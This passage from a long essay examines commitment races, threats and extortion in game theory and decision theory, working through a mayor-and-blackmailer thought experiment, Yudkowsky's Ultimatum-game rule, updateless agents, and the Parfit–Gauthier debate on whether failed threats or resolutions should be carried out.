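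Careful exceptions don't solve the problem. A refuser might say, "I will never pay, except in the following cases", and leave room to add cases later. The refuser may then realise that some bosses will threaten no matter what the list contains. Adding an exception for them invites other bosses to become like them, as with the mayor's program that conceded only to unconditional bosses. Without the exception, the refuser will clash with any such bosses who already exist.

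The race also depends on being able to make commitments that hold. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat. An AI system that can alter its own code might be able to bind itself, and might also have less reason than a person to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

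Changing the rules could remove some of the pressure to commit first. Under *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol, players can take back their commitments until a set time, so nobody gains by committing early. But if players could end this period themselves, they would have a new race to end it.

### How much should an agent learn first?

An updateless agent acts as though it had already committed, but Soto argues that this only moves the problem of racing to commit first, because something has to determine which earlier beliefs, or *prior*, the agent goes by.

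Soto introduces the difficulty with the Counterfactual Mugging problem. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. An agent that acts on that news won't pay, so it forgoes the average gain of $450.

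The same problem can arise if the coin is replaced with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. The agent could answer this by calculation, without observing anything in the world, and acting on the answer could leave it worse off. But knowing more mathematics is generally useful, so the agent faces a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not letting what it learns affect what it does.

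Thinking about an opponent involves the same trade-off. A driver in Chicken who waits to see what the other does gives the other a reason to go straight. Merely thinking about the other driver's incentives may have the same effect, because the first driver can learn from them what the other will do. An agent that fears this may commit at once, based on its first vague impressions.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, the procedure for deciding must itself either depend on that information or not. Suppose the mayor watches the boss's video and then considers whether to take it into account. If that decision depends on how determined the boss looks, the boss has a reason to look determined. If the mayor decided beforehand to disregard every such video, watching this one makes no difference.

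Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely, but said it must decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns. Letting more of them depend on it helps the agent respond well to some opponents but allows others to exploit it. Soto knows of no rule that makes this choice correctly for every prior, so the danger from differing priors remains.

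One commenter proposed a fixed rule under which an agent would act on the results of its own calculations but stay updateless about its observations. Agents would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that this would work if every agent followed the same rule, but that an agent that didn't might exploit those that did.

Greater intelligence may not settle the matter either. As a Go player improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining between advanced agents is more like playing the copy. Such agents may get better at coordinating but also at taking a little more for themselves. Soto allows that they might discover which subjects are usually safe to think about, and have little trouble in practice.

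### Refusing to look

If commitments work only on those who know about them, a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. The opponent then gains nothing by throwing out the wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't see it happen. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

The mayor's equivalent is never to open a video from the boss. The boss has to know this before going to the hypnotist, because a boss who expects the mayor to watch will still make the video. Refusing to watch is therefore a kind of commitment, since the mayor is bound to act on prior beliefs and needs the boss to find out in time. The boss can still see what the mayor does, and the mayor is now also racing to commit first.

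Refusing without watching hurts mayors whose boss is committed anyway. Suppose every boss commits by making a video when dealing with mayors who watch and adapt. A mayor who watches then loses 10, while one who refuses without watching loses 100 if the boss is committed and nothing otherwise. So refusing without watching is worthwhile only if it reduces the share of committed bosses from all of them to fewer than one in ten.

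A driver might try to keep the advantage of a blindfold and still avoid crashes by adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. The scanner can prevent some crashes, but only by restoring the information that the blindfold was meant to block. If both drivers have scanners, they are playing ordinary Chicken again. A mayor who can reliably disregard the video after learning about it doesn't need a blindfold, because a blindfold helps only someone who would give in after seeing the video.

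### When the order is known

Harrenstein and colleagues study games in which players make binding commitments in a fixed order that everyone knows. A player's commitment can be conditional on what later players do. They prove that in a two-player game, someone who can make such commitments never does worse by committing first than by committing second.

One of their examples shows how it works. Row chooses top or bottom, and Column chooses left or right.

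| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | Row 2, Column 2 | Row 0, Column 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | Row 1, Column 3 | Row 3, Column 1 |

If Column, like the baron, commits first and acts last, the best commitment is to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3. Without a binding commitment the threat would not be credible, because once Row had played top, Column would rather play left and get 2.

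Committing first helps only if the commitment is of the right kind. In rock-paper-scissors, committing first to a particular move is a disadvantage, because the other player can choose whatever beats it, but committing first to the rule "I will play whatever beats your move" wins.

The mayor and the boss fit the theorem, since each does better by committing first and leaving the other to adapt.

With three players, going first can be a disadvantage. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which two players, Row and Mat, always receive the same payoff as each other. If Mat commits first, the third player can secure a payoff of 2 for herself and leave Row and Mat with 1 each. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can use an effective threat against the third player to get 2 each for Row and Mat. Mat therefore does better by letting Row, who has the stronger threat, go first.

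The theorem takes the order of commitment as given. Harrenstein and colleagues say that circumstances determine the order, but they don't examine how. In a commitment race, the two sides compete over that order, so predicting the result requires a model that doesn't fix it in advance.

### A reason to yield, or a fact to adapt to?

The mayor has a good reason to pay on election night, but would have the same reason if a computer fault had started the blackmail program and nobody could stop it. We wouldn't conclude that the program deserved to be paid. The mayor's reason depends on what can still be changed, and the fact that the boss committed first explains only how that situation arose.

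Suppose instead that the boss made the video on Monday and the mayor, not knowing about it, went to the hypnotist on Tuesday. The threat is still carried out, and they get −1 and −100. Committing first did not help the boss, because the mayor learned about the commitment too late to adapt. The mayor did not ignore any reason to give way, since there was no sign of a threat on Tuesday.

The order of commitment could still matter as a convention. At some junctions, the driver who arrives first goes first. This rule makes everyone safer by settling who waits, even though arriving first doesn't make a driver more deserving. The boss and the mayor could accept a similar rule that the earlier public commitment stands. It would prevent clashes whenever both could tell which commitment came first, and it would give the second side a reason to yield beyond having no better option.

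But such a rule rewards committing early. Bosses would bind themselves before they knew who was running for mayor, and politicians would see the hypnotist before entering politics. Each side would commit knowing less and less about whom it would face or what the other side would demand. It may also be impossible to say who was first in logical time, because the two sides can anticipate each other before either has done anything. And the rule would have favoured the early mayors with their livestreams, just as it favours the boss with the video, so it gives neither threateners nor refusers a general reason to yield to the other.

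## Should a refuser ignore a threatener who was already committed?

The boss made the video expecting the new mayor to watch it, see that nobody could stop the threat, and pay. A boss who expected the mayor to refuse anyway would not have made the threat.

The argument for ignoring even a threatener who committed first is that threateners bind themselves because they expect targets to concede to bound threateners. If a target responds the same way whether the threatener bound itself years ago, yesterday or not at all, a threatener that knows this gains nothing by binding itself. But a target that makes an exception for commitments already in place gives every threatener a reason to have one in place. On this view, the mayor should ask what bosses would do if they knew how the mayor answers such videos, not whether this boss can still back down.

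Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent looks committed, and that nobody could get more out of him by committing first. He doesn't always refuse, but he concedes rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable.

### A demand for six dollars

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the Ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide $10. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each would be fair, and the proposer demands $6.

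Yudkowsky explains in *Ultimatum Game* (2016) why two simple policies for splitting $10 do badly. A responder who accepts anything will get low offers. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks that $4.99 is fair. If the proposer asks for $6, Yudkowsky's responder accepts the remaining $4 with probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for $5. The probability has to be under 5/6 because at exactly 5/6 the proposer would lose nothing by asking for more.

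Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars, where *q* is below 5, with probability [5/(10 − *q*)]^1.01. The exponent makes the proposer's average takings fall slightly as the offer shrinks.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
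| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder who faces a demand for $6 gets about 67 cents less on average than by taking the $4. But no proposer who knows the policy has a reason to demand more than $5.

Human players also make low offers unprofitable, and more sharply. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, responders accept $5 in 96 percent of cases, $4 in 79 percent, $3 in 45 percent and $1 in 20 percent. A proposer who offers $3 therefore earns $3.15 on average, while one who offers half earns $4.80.

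The extra harshness may have a purpose. Suppose a responder accepts offers of $3 with 70 percent probability, so a proposer who demands $7 averages $4.90, slightly less than from demanding $5. If more than one player in 14 is a softer type who accepts $3 with 90 percent probability, and the proposer can't tell the two types apart, demanding $7 pays better. A rule that only just removes the profit therefore works only when proposers can recognise the people who follow it.

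The rule also takes the fair division as given. Yudkowsky presents the rule as an informal suggestion and notes that nobody has derived a solution from first principles in any plausible decision theory.

### What the rule costs

The rule extends to other games if the target knows the threatener's payoffs and has some idea of a fair outcome. Let *g* be what the threatener would gain, compared with the fair outcome, if the target conceded, and *l* what it would lose if the target refused. When the target refuses with probability *r*, threatening changes the threatener's expected payoff by *g*(1 − *r*) − *lr*, which is negative if *r* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *l*). For the demand for $6, *g* is 1 and *l* is 5, so the responder has to refuse slightly more than one time in six.

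In one game of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which both might regard as fair. Now one driver commits to going straight. That driver gets 3 more than the fair outcome if the other swerves, and 102 less if they crash. To make committing worse on average than the coin toss, the other driver needs to refuse with probability just over 3/105, and can swerve about 97 percent of the time. The refusing driver then averages about −3.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

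The mayor's position is much worse. The mayor and the boss have no gains to divide, so the natural fair outcome is the one without a threat, which is worth 0 to the boss. The boss profits if the mayor pays with probability above 1/21, so the mayor has to pay less often than that. Against a boss who has already committed, the mayor can then expect at best 1/21 × −10 plus 20/21 × −100, or about −95.7, which is barely better than the −100 from refusing every time.

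| Demand | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Refusal needed | Target's average under the rule | Target's payoff from always conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 out of $10 | 1 | 5 | over 17% | 3.3 | 4 |
| Going straight in Chicken | 3 | 102 | over 2.9% | −3.8 | −1 |
| The baron's blackmail | 10 | 100 | over 9% | −18.2 | −10 |
| The boss's blackmail | 20 | 1 | over 95% | −95.7 | −10 |

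In bargaining, a demander who pushes too hard loses a fair share of a deal that both sides wanted, so a small chance of refusal is enough to outweigh a slightly better share. In pure extortion there is no deal to lose. If the threat fails, the threatener loses only the resources used to carry it out, which can be tiny even when the harm to the target is enormous.

The baron is an extortionist too, but he would lose 100 by revealing the affair, so the countess can deter him by refusing about one time in eleven. When targets always paid, the baron had no reason to care how much carrying out his threat would hurt him. If targets follow this rule, threateners do better with threats that would hurt them little to carry out, and those are the threats that targets lose the most by resisting.

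The mayor gets the −95.7 only if the boss is committed despite the rule, so whether the rule is worth having depends on how many such bosses there are and where they come from.

### Fields, boulders and robots

In Yudkowsky's example, a farmer should accept a field's "offer" of grain even if it is unfairly small, because accepting poor harvests doesn't cause fields to yield less. A robot programmed to reject any offer below $9 is different if somebody designed it. Yudkowsky would offer it the $9 with at most 55 percent probability, because a player who gave in to simple machines would give opponents a reason to turn themselves into simple machines.

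Defenders of the general rule also apply it to a "stone" with a threat written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed in a game with known payoffs. In the game of Chicken above, they say a driver facing a stone should swerve about 97 percent of the time, the same as against an opponent who could still respond. If the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, they advise refusing.

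One critic pointed out that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car knows nothing about the boulder's payoffs either, and obviously ought to swerve. The defenders agree about ordinary boulders, because swerving doesn't cause more of them to roll down the hill. But swerving does bring more boulders if somebody pushes them at drivers who are known to swerve. The rule also doesn't cover a lender who repossesses a house to recover the money, because repossession serves the lender's interest anyway and so is a warning, not a threat.

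People seem to draw a similar distinction in experiments. Research that Yudkowsky cites found that responders in the Ultimatum game are far more likely to accept $2 if the rules stop the proposer from offering more. The responder's share is just as small, but refusing it would not discourage a proposer from being greedy.

A threatener can also act through someone who has no power to negotiate. A company may give its customer service staff no authority to change its terms, so arguing with them is useless. The staff cannot adapt to the customer's policy, but the company chose to send them and keeps the money. The hypnotised boss resembles these staff because, before the hypnosis, the boss could still adapt and arranged the threat in the hope of getting 20.

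### Conceding only to threateners nobody made

If origin matters, the mayor may not need to treat all committed bosses alike. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a more selective policy for the countess. She refuses blackmailers who would leave her alone if they knew she was bound to refuse. She pays those who would blackmail her anyway, unless they became that way because she pays such blackmailers. She therefore pays only irrational blackmailers whom nobody deliberately made irrational.

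The last condition fixes the mayor's program that rewarded bosses for becoming unconditional. Under the countess's policy, a mayor would pay a boss born with an irresistible urge to blackmail but refuse the boss in the video. Paying the first boss avoids a loss of 100 without giving the second a reason to visit the hypnotist.

Another reader objected that she would then be open to "any old normal blackmailer". The commenter replied that most normal blackmailers don't bother people they know are immune, so they aren't irrational enough to qualify for payment. Yudkowsky's summary in the same discussion was "respond to offers, not to threats", but he offered it as the most likely resolution, not a worked-out procedure.

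*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* shows what such a policy implies in a symmetrical version of the Ultimatum game. Each player names a whole number of dollars. If the total is $10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. One player follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes updateless and functional decision theory. An LDT player chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure will do wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

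Against a rock with "$9" painted on it, the LDT player names $1 and leaves the rock $9, because naming any higher number would get the player nothing. A second LDT player in the rock's place would average at most $5, since the game treats both players alike. If that second player turned itself into a $9 rock to get the larger share, the first would refuse to name $1, so a rock gets the $9 only if nobody made it for that purpose.

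The post then proves that no way of choosing is best in every such game. If a player always names $1 against a $9 rock, the rock does better against that player than a copy of the player would. If the player sometimes names more than $1, the player does worse against the rock than someone who always names $1.

Critics objected to the first half of the proof because the LDT opponent responds to how a player chose $9 as well as to the number. They argued that any decision theory will lose if its users are penalised for using it. The post's defence was that playing against someone who reasons the same way is an ordinary problem.

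The second half matters more to the mayor, and it does not depend on this dispute. Any policy of refusing some committed bosses does worse against those bosses than paying them would. The policy can make up for this only by discouraging other bosses from committing.

### When a threatener can pass for a stone

If the mayor pays bosses who are committed by nature, other bosses have a reason to imitate them. A boss could visit the hypnotist in secret, destroy the recording and tell the mayor about a lifelong compulsion. If the mayor pays when fooled and refuses otherwise, the deception is profitable when it succeeds more than one time in 21, so the mayor's test must catch more than 95 percent of imitators. The countess could rely on a much cruder test, because the baron would profit only if he fooled her more than ten times in eleven.

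A mayor who cannot tell the two kinds of boss apart has to treat them alike. If the disguised bosses can predict the mayor's response before they bind themselves, the mayor is in the same position as one who refuses to watch videos. Refusing is then better only if fewer than one boss in ten threatens by nature.

Deliberate intention may also be the wrong test. Imagine that crime families promote members with a compulsion to blackmail because mayors pay them. No boss chose to be compulsive, but each payment helps such people reach the top. A mayor who wants fewer threats has the same reason to refuse these bosses as to refuse the hypnotised one. The useful test is whether conceding makes such threateners more common, which the mayor may find even harder to judge than whether a boss has been to a hypnotist.

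### Why anyone would nuke a rock

So far, a strategic threatener has had no good reason to threaten a known refuser. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, proposes one. It responds to Yudkowsky's passage on a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100. A player can threaten a naive opponent with Nuke unless the opponent cooperates, and then defect. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would make this threat against a rock that always defects, because the threat's only purpose is to change the opponent's choice. He concludes that an agent that loses by responding to such threats should behave like the rock, but still be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides.

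The post imagines a threatener that nukes the rock anyway, to show its other victims that turning into a rock gives no protection, so that they keep surrendering. This threatener accepts an occasional nuclear exchange to keep them obedient. Its opponent is in effect playing Chicken against someone who never swerves.

Here the threatener has committed itself deliberately, for a sensible reason that has little to do with its current target. Suppose the boss expects to deal with another mayor next year, and exposing this year's mayor costs 1. If the exposure raises the chance of a payment of 20 next year by more than five percentage points, the expected gain exceeds the cost. The boss then profits whether this year's mayor pays or refuses, so even certain refusal doesn't deter the boss. If we count these later gains, the boss is giving a warning in Parfit's sense, and the argument for ignoring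 threats no longer applies.

*Blackmail, continued* considers threateners who make examples of people in this way. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, they would realise that punishing updateless agents has no effect on how other kinds of agent behave, so a perfectly rational prosecutor would not bother to threaten updateless agents. Since people are neither perfectly rational nor able to read minds, the post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

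That conclusion depends on what the onlookers learn. Next year's mayor learns something from an exposure only if the mayor can't already see whether the boss is serious. Making an example is therefore a better reason to threaten refusers when there is little transparency, whereas the case for refusing is strongest when there is a lot.

One reply to *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* estimates that, under the payoffs it assumes, conceding to everyone who looks like a natural extortionist becomes the better policy once the share of natural extortionists passes 7.27 percent. Its author thinks the real share is probably lower.

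Another reader asked how to classify an extortionist that commits because it expects nearly everyone it meets to give in, and accepts the risk of meeting an occasional refuser. Defenders of refusing would still count this as a threat, since the extortionist exists only because some agents concede. But that classification doesn't help a lone refuser. With the payoffs in the running example, committing is profitable for the boss unless more than 20 mayors in 21 refuse. Unless the boss can recognise a refuser before committing, one extra refuser among many compliant mayors loses 100 without changing the boss's decision.

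Another reply suggests that a prudent extortionist would do better than the one in the post, because it would leave rocks alone and could cooperate with others of its own kind. But if a prudent extortionist meets one of the original kind, they destroy each other.

The post's author later pointed to probabilistic concession as an answer. The target sometimes gives in, but refuses often enough that the extortionist would have done better on average through mutual cooperation. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 to the extortionist, successful extortion is worth 3, and a failed threat leaves it 102 worse off than cooperating, then refusing slightly more than 1 percent of the time is enough. This works as long as the extortionist doesn't recover most of the 102 by frightening its other victims.

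### Punishing the policy itself

Soto's more general objection to Yudkowsky's rule is that the other player can look at the rule and punish the responder for having it. The rule is attractive if the other player will instead take it as given and adapt to it.

Suppose a proposer thinks it fair to keep $7. If the responder's policy is to accept a demand for $7, the proposer makes that demand. If the policy penalises demands above $5, the proposer refuses any division. The responder therefore gets $3 by adopting the proposer's standard and nothing by keeping its own. In Soto's version, the punishment grows with the distance between the two standards, but the effect is the same. A boss could likewise expose any mayor whose policy is to refuse committed threateners, so that a mayor loses 100 by having the policy and 10 by dropping it.

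The reasoning that supports Yudkowsky's rule also supports this counter-policy. Each side tries to shape the other's incentives, which works only if the other responds, and as DiGiovanni also objected, nothing guarantees that it will. Soto describes a trade-off in which an agent should try to influence an opponent it expects to have thought one step less than it has, and adapt to one it expects to have thought one step further.

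Yudkowsky denies that superintelligent agents would play what he calls the ordinal game, in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher one gets $9. He expects any two agents above some minimum level of intelligence to act so that neither gains by being more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent insisted on playing the ordinal game, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent chose.

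This shows that a player can make climbing to higher levels pointless. But a fixed refusal of anything below $9 is itself a committed demand. If two players each mistook the other for someone playing the ordinal game, both would insist on $9 and get nothing.

Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy, but asked why most would. The principle that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, applied to policies rather than shares of money, so agents may disagree about it just as they disagree about the $5. A newly built superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will adapt to whatever it does, which would give it good reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky had said of the player stuck in the ordinal game, "Sucks to be them!" Soto answered that it is also bad for the player who turned down the last dollar,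 and perhaps for a player who could have made aggressive demands that some others would have accepted.

Ignoring earlier commitments therefore protects a refuser from threateners that examine its policy before they commit and then treat that policy as settled. But it doesn't show why threateners, rather than refusers, should treat the other side's policy as settled. If threateners examine the policy in order to punish it, the refuser must again choose between holding firm and adapting.

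Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory, and wasn't sure a good solution existed even in principle. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he didn't know how to resolve. He had described properties he thought a solution must have, but didn't know how to derive one.

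## Is it rational to refuse, or to execute, once deterrence has failed?

Suppose the new mayor never reached the hypnotist but had firmly resolved to refuse all blackmail, expecting this to keep blackmailers away. The boss's video arrives anyway. Making the resolution was sensible, but keeping it now will leave the mayor 90 worse off than paying would. A boss who relied on willpower instead of hypnosis faces a similar choice after a refusal, because calling off the exposure would leave the boss 1 better off.

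Parfit and Gauthier argued for years about whether a commitment that was rational to make is still rational to act on once it has failed to deter. If it is, the mayor has a reason to hold out even on election night. That could give refusers priority if threateners don't have the same reason to carry out their threats.

### The island and the coconut

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. Both are transparent, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. Then one of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other his slave by regularly threatening to explode it. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by defying him.

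The slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. If the master then threatened him, the master would have to blow them both up and would gain nothing. The master might still make a threat by mistake, but slavery is so wretched that the slave should take this small risk.

The escape works only because the master had not also become a committed threatener, and Parfit calls this oversight foolish. In an appendix, he remarks that a threat-ignorer could be a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. He adds that each member of a large transparent society might gain by becoming both, whatever the others did, but that all might be worse off if everyone did so.

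Back on the island, both men have bad luck. The former master forgets for a moment that the other has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they die.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer. If he could do so only by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, it was rational to acquire that belief too. But refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because he knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit calls him "rationally irrational". The same reasoning applies to the master, who gains nothing by setting off the bomb.

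### Three principles

Gauthier thought we should judge dispositions by their benefits, and acts by the dispositions they come from. He was mainly interested in promises. People known to be trustworthy can enter agreements that others can't, so he argued that it is rational to be trustworthy, and therefore to keep a promise even when breaking it would be more beneficial. Parfit uses threats to test this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), where he considers three versions of it.

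According to principle (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better. The freed slave meets this condition, so he should refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

He later adopted principle (B), which requires that you still have reason to believe acquiring the disposition made your life go better. The fatal threat normally shows the slave that it didn't, so he can hand over the coconut. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the slave would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has then been good for him on the whole, even if it kills him today, and by (B) he should still refuse.

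Death might seem little worse than returning to slavery, so Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the man gives up the coconut, he will soon be free. Even Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to lose his disposition. Parfit sees no reason why it would be rational to act on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

Principle (C) avoids this because it depends on present effects. Under it, acting on a disposition is rational if you have reason to believe that having the disposition is making your life go better now. Parfit thinks Gauthier could retreat to this principle and seemed to accept it when discussing a case based on one of Schelling's. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threatening him is pointless. While drugged,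 the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

The robber already knows what the drug does, so these acts achieve nothing. But they come from a disposition that is very useful to the man at that moment, so (C) implies that they are rational. Parfit finds this hard to believe. If Gauthier retreated to (C), he would also lose his defence of promises. Someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would be better off without a trustworthy disposition for just that long, so (C) would permit breaking it.

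None of the principles distinguishes the mayor from the boss. Under (A), the mayor should refuse and the boss should execute, as long as each had good grounds for the original resolution. Under (B), each should follow through if, and only if, the resolution has done them more good than harm overall. Under (C), both should give way once their resolutions are doing only harm.

On Parfit's view, hypnosis that leaves a mayor unable to pay doesn't make refusing rational. He argues that an act can still be the rational one when only the person's own desires or dispositions stand in its way. The strength of the disposition may excuse the mayor without justifying the refusal.

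### Does a good plan justify every part of it?

Gauthier also defended his view with an argument about nuclear deterrence. A state may be able to prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would be pointless and suicidal. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming this intention could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

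Parfit replies that the policy doesn't require those actions. The intention to retaliate deters the enemy, and if it succeeds, there is no retaliation. More generally, the acts that follow from a useful disposition can be unwelcome side effects of having it. The mayor can accept that being a refuser was worth the risk of a clash without thinking that he has any reason to refuse when the clash comes.

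A mayor who expects to think refusal foolish when the video arrives may still be unable to firmly intend to refuse, and a boss who can read the mayor's mind will notice. Gauthier thought we could not intend to retaliate if we believed retaliating would be irrational. Parfit allows that this may often be true. We might then need drugs or hypnosis to form the intention, or might benefit from changing our beliefs about rationality. But a useful belief can still be false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the rewards would not make the beliefs true.

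Mark Vorobej raised a different objection, which Duncan MacIntosh discusses in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). Vorobej grants that a rational act is one that comes from the best disposition to have. Before an attack, the best disposition may be to retaliate, but after an attack, the best disposition is to refrain. So even someone who accepts Gauthier's view should change dispositions once deterrence has failed. Potential attackers can foresee this change, so the original intention won't deter them.

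Gauthier could reply that it is best to be someone who chooses a disposition once and then sticks to it. MacIntosh answers that the problem recurs, because after an attack it is best to be someone who reconsiders. The mayor has the same problem, because the best disposition changes from never reconsidering, on the day before the video, to reconsidering, on election night.

### Gauthier's later test

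In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier gave up his defence of nuclear deterrence and proposed a stricter test. Someone who has made a commitment should compare how life will go if they keep it with how it would have gone if they had never made any such commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, they should keep it, even if breaking it would be better. Otherwise the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and they should do whatever is now best.

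Promises often pass the test. Suppose a farmer gets help with the harvest by promising to help a neighbour a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing further by returning the help, but helping and being helped is still better for the farmer than harvesting alone, so the farmer should keep the promise. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should also pay, provided it is worth $100 to the buyer. A person who carelessly promises to meet someone when they need to be preparing for an important interview would have done better to promise nothing, so that promise fails the test.

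Gauthier accepts a stranger result in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning the money has either arrived or not, so drinking would only make you ill. Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink, but Gauthier thinks it is, because you are better off with the million and the illness than if you had never formed the intention.

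Carrying out a single failed threat, by contrast, normally leaves the threatener worse off than never having made it. In Gauthier's story of the shared lane, the nearer farmer would have maintained the lane alone if they had made no threat. Carrying out the failed threat leaves them with no usable lane, which is worse. A rational agent who knows that carrying out a threat would leave them worse off in this way can't sincerely make it.

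The test also rules out some good gambles. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer would get 5 by harvesting alone. If the farmer exchanges help with a neighbour, there is an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. But the neighbour will agree only if the farmer promises to return the help however things turn out. If the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise yields 0 instead of 5 and so fails the test. The farmer can foresee this and therefore can't sincerely make the promise.

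MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, makes a similar complaint about how Gauthier's test handles deterrence. If an enemy is sure to attack an undefended state and very unlikely to attack one that threatens to retaliate, the threat is well worth the risk. An agent who follows Gauthier's test accepts a certain disaster to avoid a small risk of having to carry out a disastrous threat.

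Gauthier partly meets this difficulty by applying the test to whole policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose money, but the firm should compare how it has done under the policy with how it would have done without it. If the policy has prevented enough price cuts, the firm can carry out a failed threat and still be better off for having the policy.

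However, a rational policy can't include what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic threat*, one that would be utterly disastrous for the threatener to carry out, even if the threat is very unlikely to fail. If it did fail, the harm from carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain, so the threatener would have no reason to go through with it.

### The test on election night

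In a single encounter, both sides fail the test. A boss who carries out the threat gets −1, but would have got 0 by never threatening. A mayor who refuses a committed boss gets −100, but would have paid and got −10 without the resolution to refuse.

The order of their choices matters, though, because the boss executes only after the mayor has refused. If the boss is free to reconsider and follows Gauthier's test, the threat is empty, just as it would be if the boss looked only forward, and the mayor comes out ahead by refusing. The hypnotised boss can't reconsider, so only the mayor can still apply the test, and the mayor should pay.

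When both sides have policies, the result depends on how often each policy succeeds. We assume that the mayor would pay every blackmailer without a policy of refusing, and that the boss would get nothing without a policy of threatening.

| Policy | Gain from each success | Cost of each clash | Passes the test if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss always threatens and executes | 20, when a mayor pays | 1 | there is at least one payment for every 20 clashes |
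| Mayor always refuses | 10, when a blackmailer stays away | 90 more than paying | at least nine blackmailers stay away for every clash |

Both policies can pass Gauthier's test at once. Suppose that the boss has already collected 20 from an earlier mayor, and that the new mayor's reputation has kept ten other blackmailers away. If the new mayor refuses and the boss executes the threat, the boss has still gained 19 from the policy of threatening. The mayor has lost 100, but would have lost 110 by paying all eleven blackmailers. By this test, the mayor should refuse and the boss should execute.

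The boss's policy passes more easily because the boss loses so little in a clash. If few mayors ever attract as many as ten blackmailers, then a mayor who refuses a committed boss is doing the equivalent of carrying out an apocalyptic threat, because the policy of refusing will never save the mayor enough to make up for the harm it risks.

Gauthier suggests that threats might still be harder to defend as rational than promises. A policy of threatening may be rational only when some other people are irrational, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance. He offers this only as a possibility and doesn't develop it.

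If every mayor refuses, a boss who threatens never collects the 20, so the policy of threatening fails. If bosses then stop making threats, the mayors lose nothing by having a policy of refusing.

But suppose every boss is already committed to threatening, whatever mayors do. A mayor who refuses then deters nobody and loses an extra 90 each time, so the policy of refusing fails Gauthier's test. If the mayors pay, the bosses collect 20 each and never have to carry out their threats, so their policy passes. The test therefore allows both a world where everyone resists and one where everyone pays. To favour resistance, Gauthier would need a further reason why rational people should end up in the first of these.

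### Learning to want the clash

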